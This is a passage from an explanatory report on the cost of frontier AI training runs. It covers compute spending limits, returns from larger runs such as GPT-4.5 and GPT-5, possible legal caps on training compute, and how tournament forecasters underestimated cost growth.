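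But spending can't keep growing this fast for long. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their computing grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, they will use about 80% of the world's total within five years. After that, their computing could grow only as fast as the whole industry's. Continuing to grow fourfold would then require investment to more than double every year, which Epoch AI thinks would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. The largest cloud companies are already running short of cash to invest. In June, Epoch AI projected that their investment would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

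A slowdown of this kind would not make the leading run cheaper. The cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year. If spending on the leading run grew at that rate from $1 billion at the start of 2027, it would reach about $8 billion by the end of 2030. If spending stopped growing, the cost would level off, but runs would keep growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year as chips improved. A single run could even become more expensive under a constant total budget. When computing capacity grows slowly, a developer gains less by waiting for a bigger cluster and has more reason to train for longer on the one it has, and doubling the length of a run doubles its cost.

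Spending would fall only if investors or customers withdrew. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the developers fragile because these companies have borrowed far ahead of their earnings, and customers' spending slowed sharply in the second half of 2026. A collapse in investment would also lower chip rents, which in early December were several times the cost of providing the chips. The surviving developers could then train very cheaply, while whoever had paid for the data centers would bear the loss.

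### Weaker returns from larger runs

Developers would also have less reason to enlarge their runs if the extra computing stopped producing much better models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, seemed to be an example. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it was widely seen as disappointing, and Josh You of Epoch AI thinks OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP and cost $1.6 billion at the earlier example's rate of $160 million per 10^26 FLOP.

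OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, the best recent case of a leading developer using a smaller final run for a new flagship model. But OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. The final run was smaller because OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning improved its models more per dollar than further pre-training did, and it was in too much of a hurry to scale up reinforcement learning first. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned how to do this scaling.

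Recent progress gives developers little reason to cut back. On Epoch AI's index of model abilities, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Developers may well spend a smaller share of their money on the final training run and more on experiments, training data and reinforcement learning. The announced cost of a model could then fall while the full cost of developing it keeps rising.

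### An agreed slowdown or a legal limit

A coordinated slowdown could give frontier developers some financial relief, as Hsiao (2026) notes in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*. Several calls to slow frontier development came in September 2026, but there is no public evidence that saving money was the motive. Anthropic's spending on computing also shows no sign of restraint. It reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters and rose again in the third.

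A legal limit on the size of training runs would have a much clearer effect on cost. If no developer could use more than 10^26 FLOP on a run, better chips would make runs at the limit cheaper. The $160 million run would cost about $55 million by the end of 2030 if the long-run trend continued. Developers could still spend the savings on experiments or on serving customers, unless the law covered those too.

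A limit on training computing meant to prevent dangerous abilities would also have to keep falling. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, points out that better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2029 could produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP today. If progress continued long enough, even a single consumer GPU might be enough to train a dangerous model, and no limit on computing would then be practical to enforce.

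Governments have so far restricted who can use models more than how large models can be. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a license before giving foreigners access to its most advanced models. The company switched them off for everyone because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, then restored general access on July 1. An interruption like this costs a developer revenue, and a long one could reduce its training budget.

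### What forecasters expected

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters, who have good records at predicting world events, and 89 experts forecast how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They had several months to argue with each other and revise their forecasts, and finished in October 2022. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates.

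| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |

Both groups' forecasts were much too low. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still going on, at a cost of $40 million by the method of Cottier and colleagues. That already exceeded the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 before they submitted it. Around the end of 2024, xAI was training Grok-3, which used more than 10^26 FLOP and probably cost well over $100 million. Their forecast growth rates were further off than their starting points. Even at the top of the experts' range, the cost would have grown from $60 million in 2024 to only $175 million by 2030, about a third of what Grok 4 cost in 2025.

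The forecasters with the lowest estimates expected the largest training runs to cost no more than $200 million even in 2050. They said that the cost seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for a few years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that "easy money" from investors might be over. They also said developers were running out of good text to train on. One team wondered whether the earlier spending had just been "researchers showing off".

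Some forecasters also expected cheaper computing, better algorithms and the reuse of existing models to offset the growth in model size. One team thought this would lead to a plateau after 2030 and possibly to lower costs. Computing did become cheaper and algorithms did improve, probably faster than most of these forecasters expected. But they wrongly assumed that developers would keep the savings rather than spend them on larger training runs. Forecasters who expected higher costs argued, more convincingly, that rich companies were competing hard and that new uses for AI would bring in the money for larger projects.

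Discussion didn't help. The experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them during the tournament, which made them less accurate.

In a later Forecasting Research Institute survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from late 2025, the median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That is growth of 17% a year. Data center growth is only an indirect guide to the cost of training, and this forecast covers all uses of the data centers, not just AI. It also looks low, since American AI data centers alone could need 100 gigawatts by then.

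Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that the leading training run will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. Epoch AI expects growth in computing to slow within a few years, but it doesn't predict a fall in spending. People who expect training to become much cheaper are mostly talking about the cost of matching existing abilities. A university or small company can reasonably expect to train a model as good as today's best for a few percent of the current price by 2030, but that model would be several years behind the leading ones.
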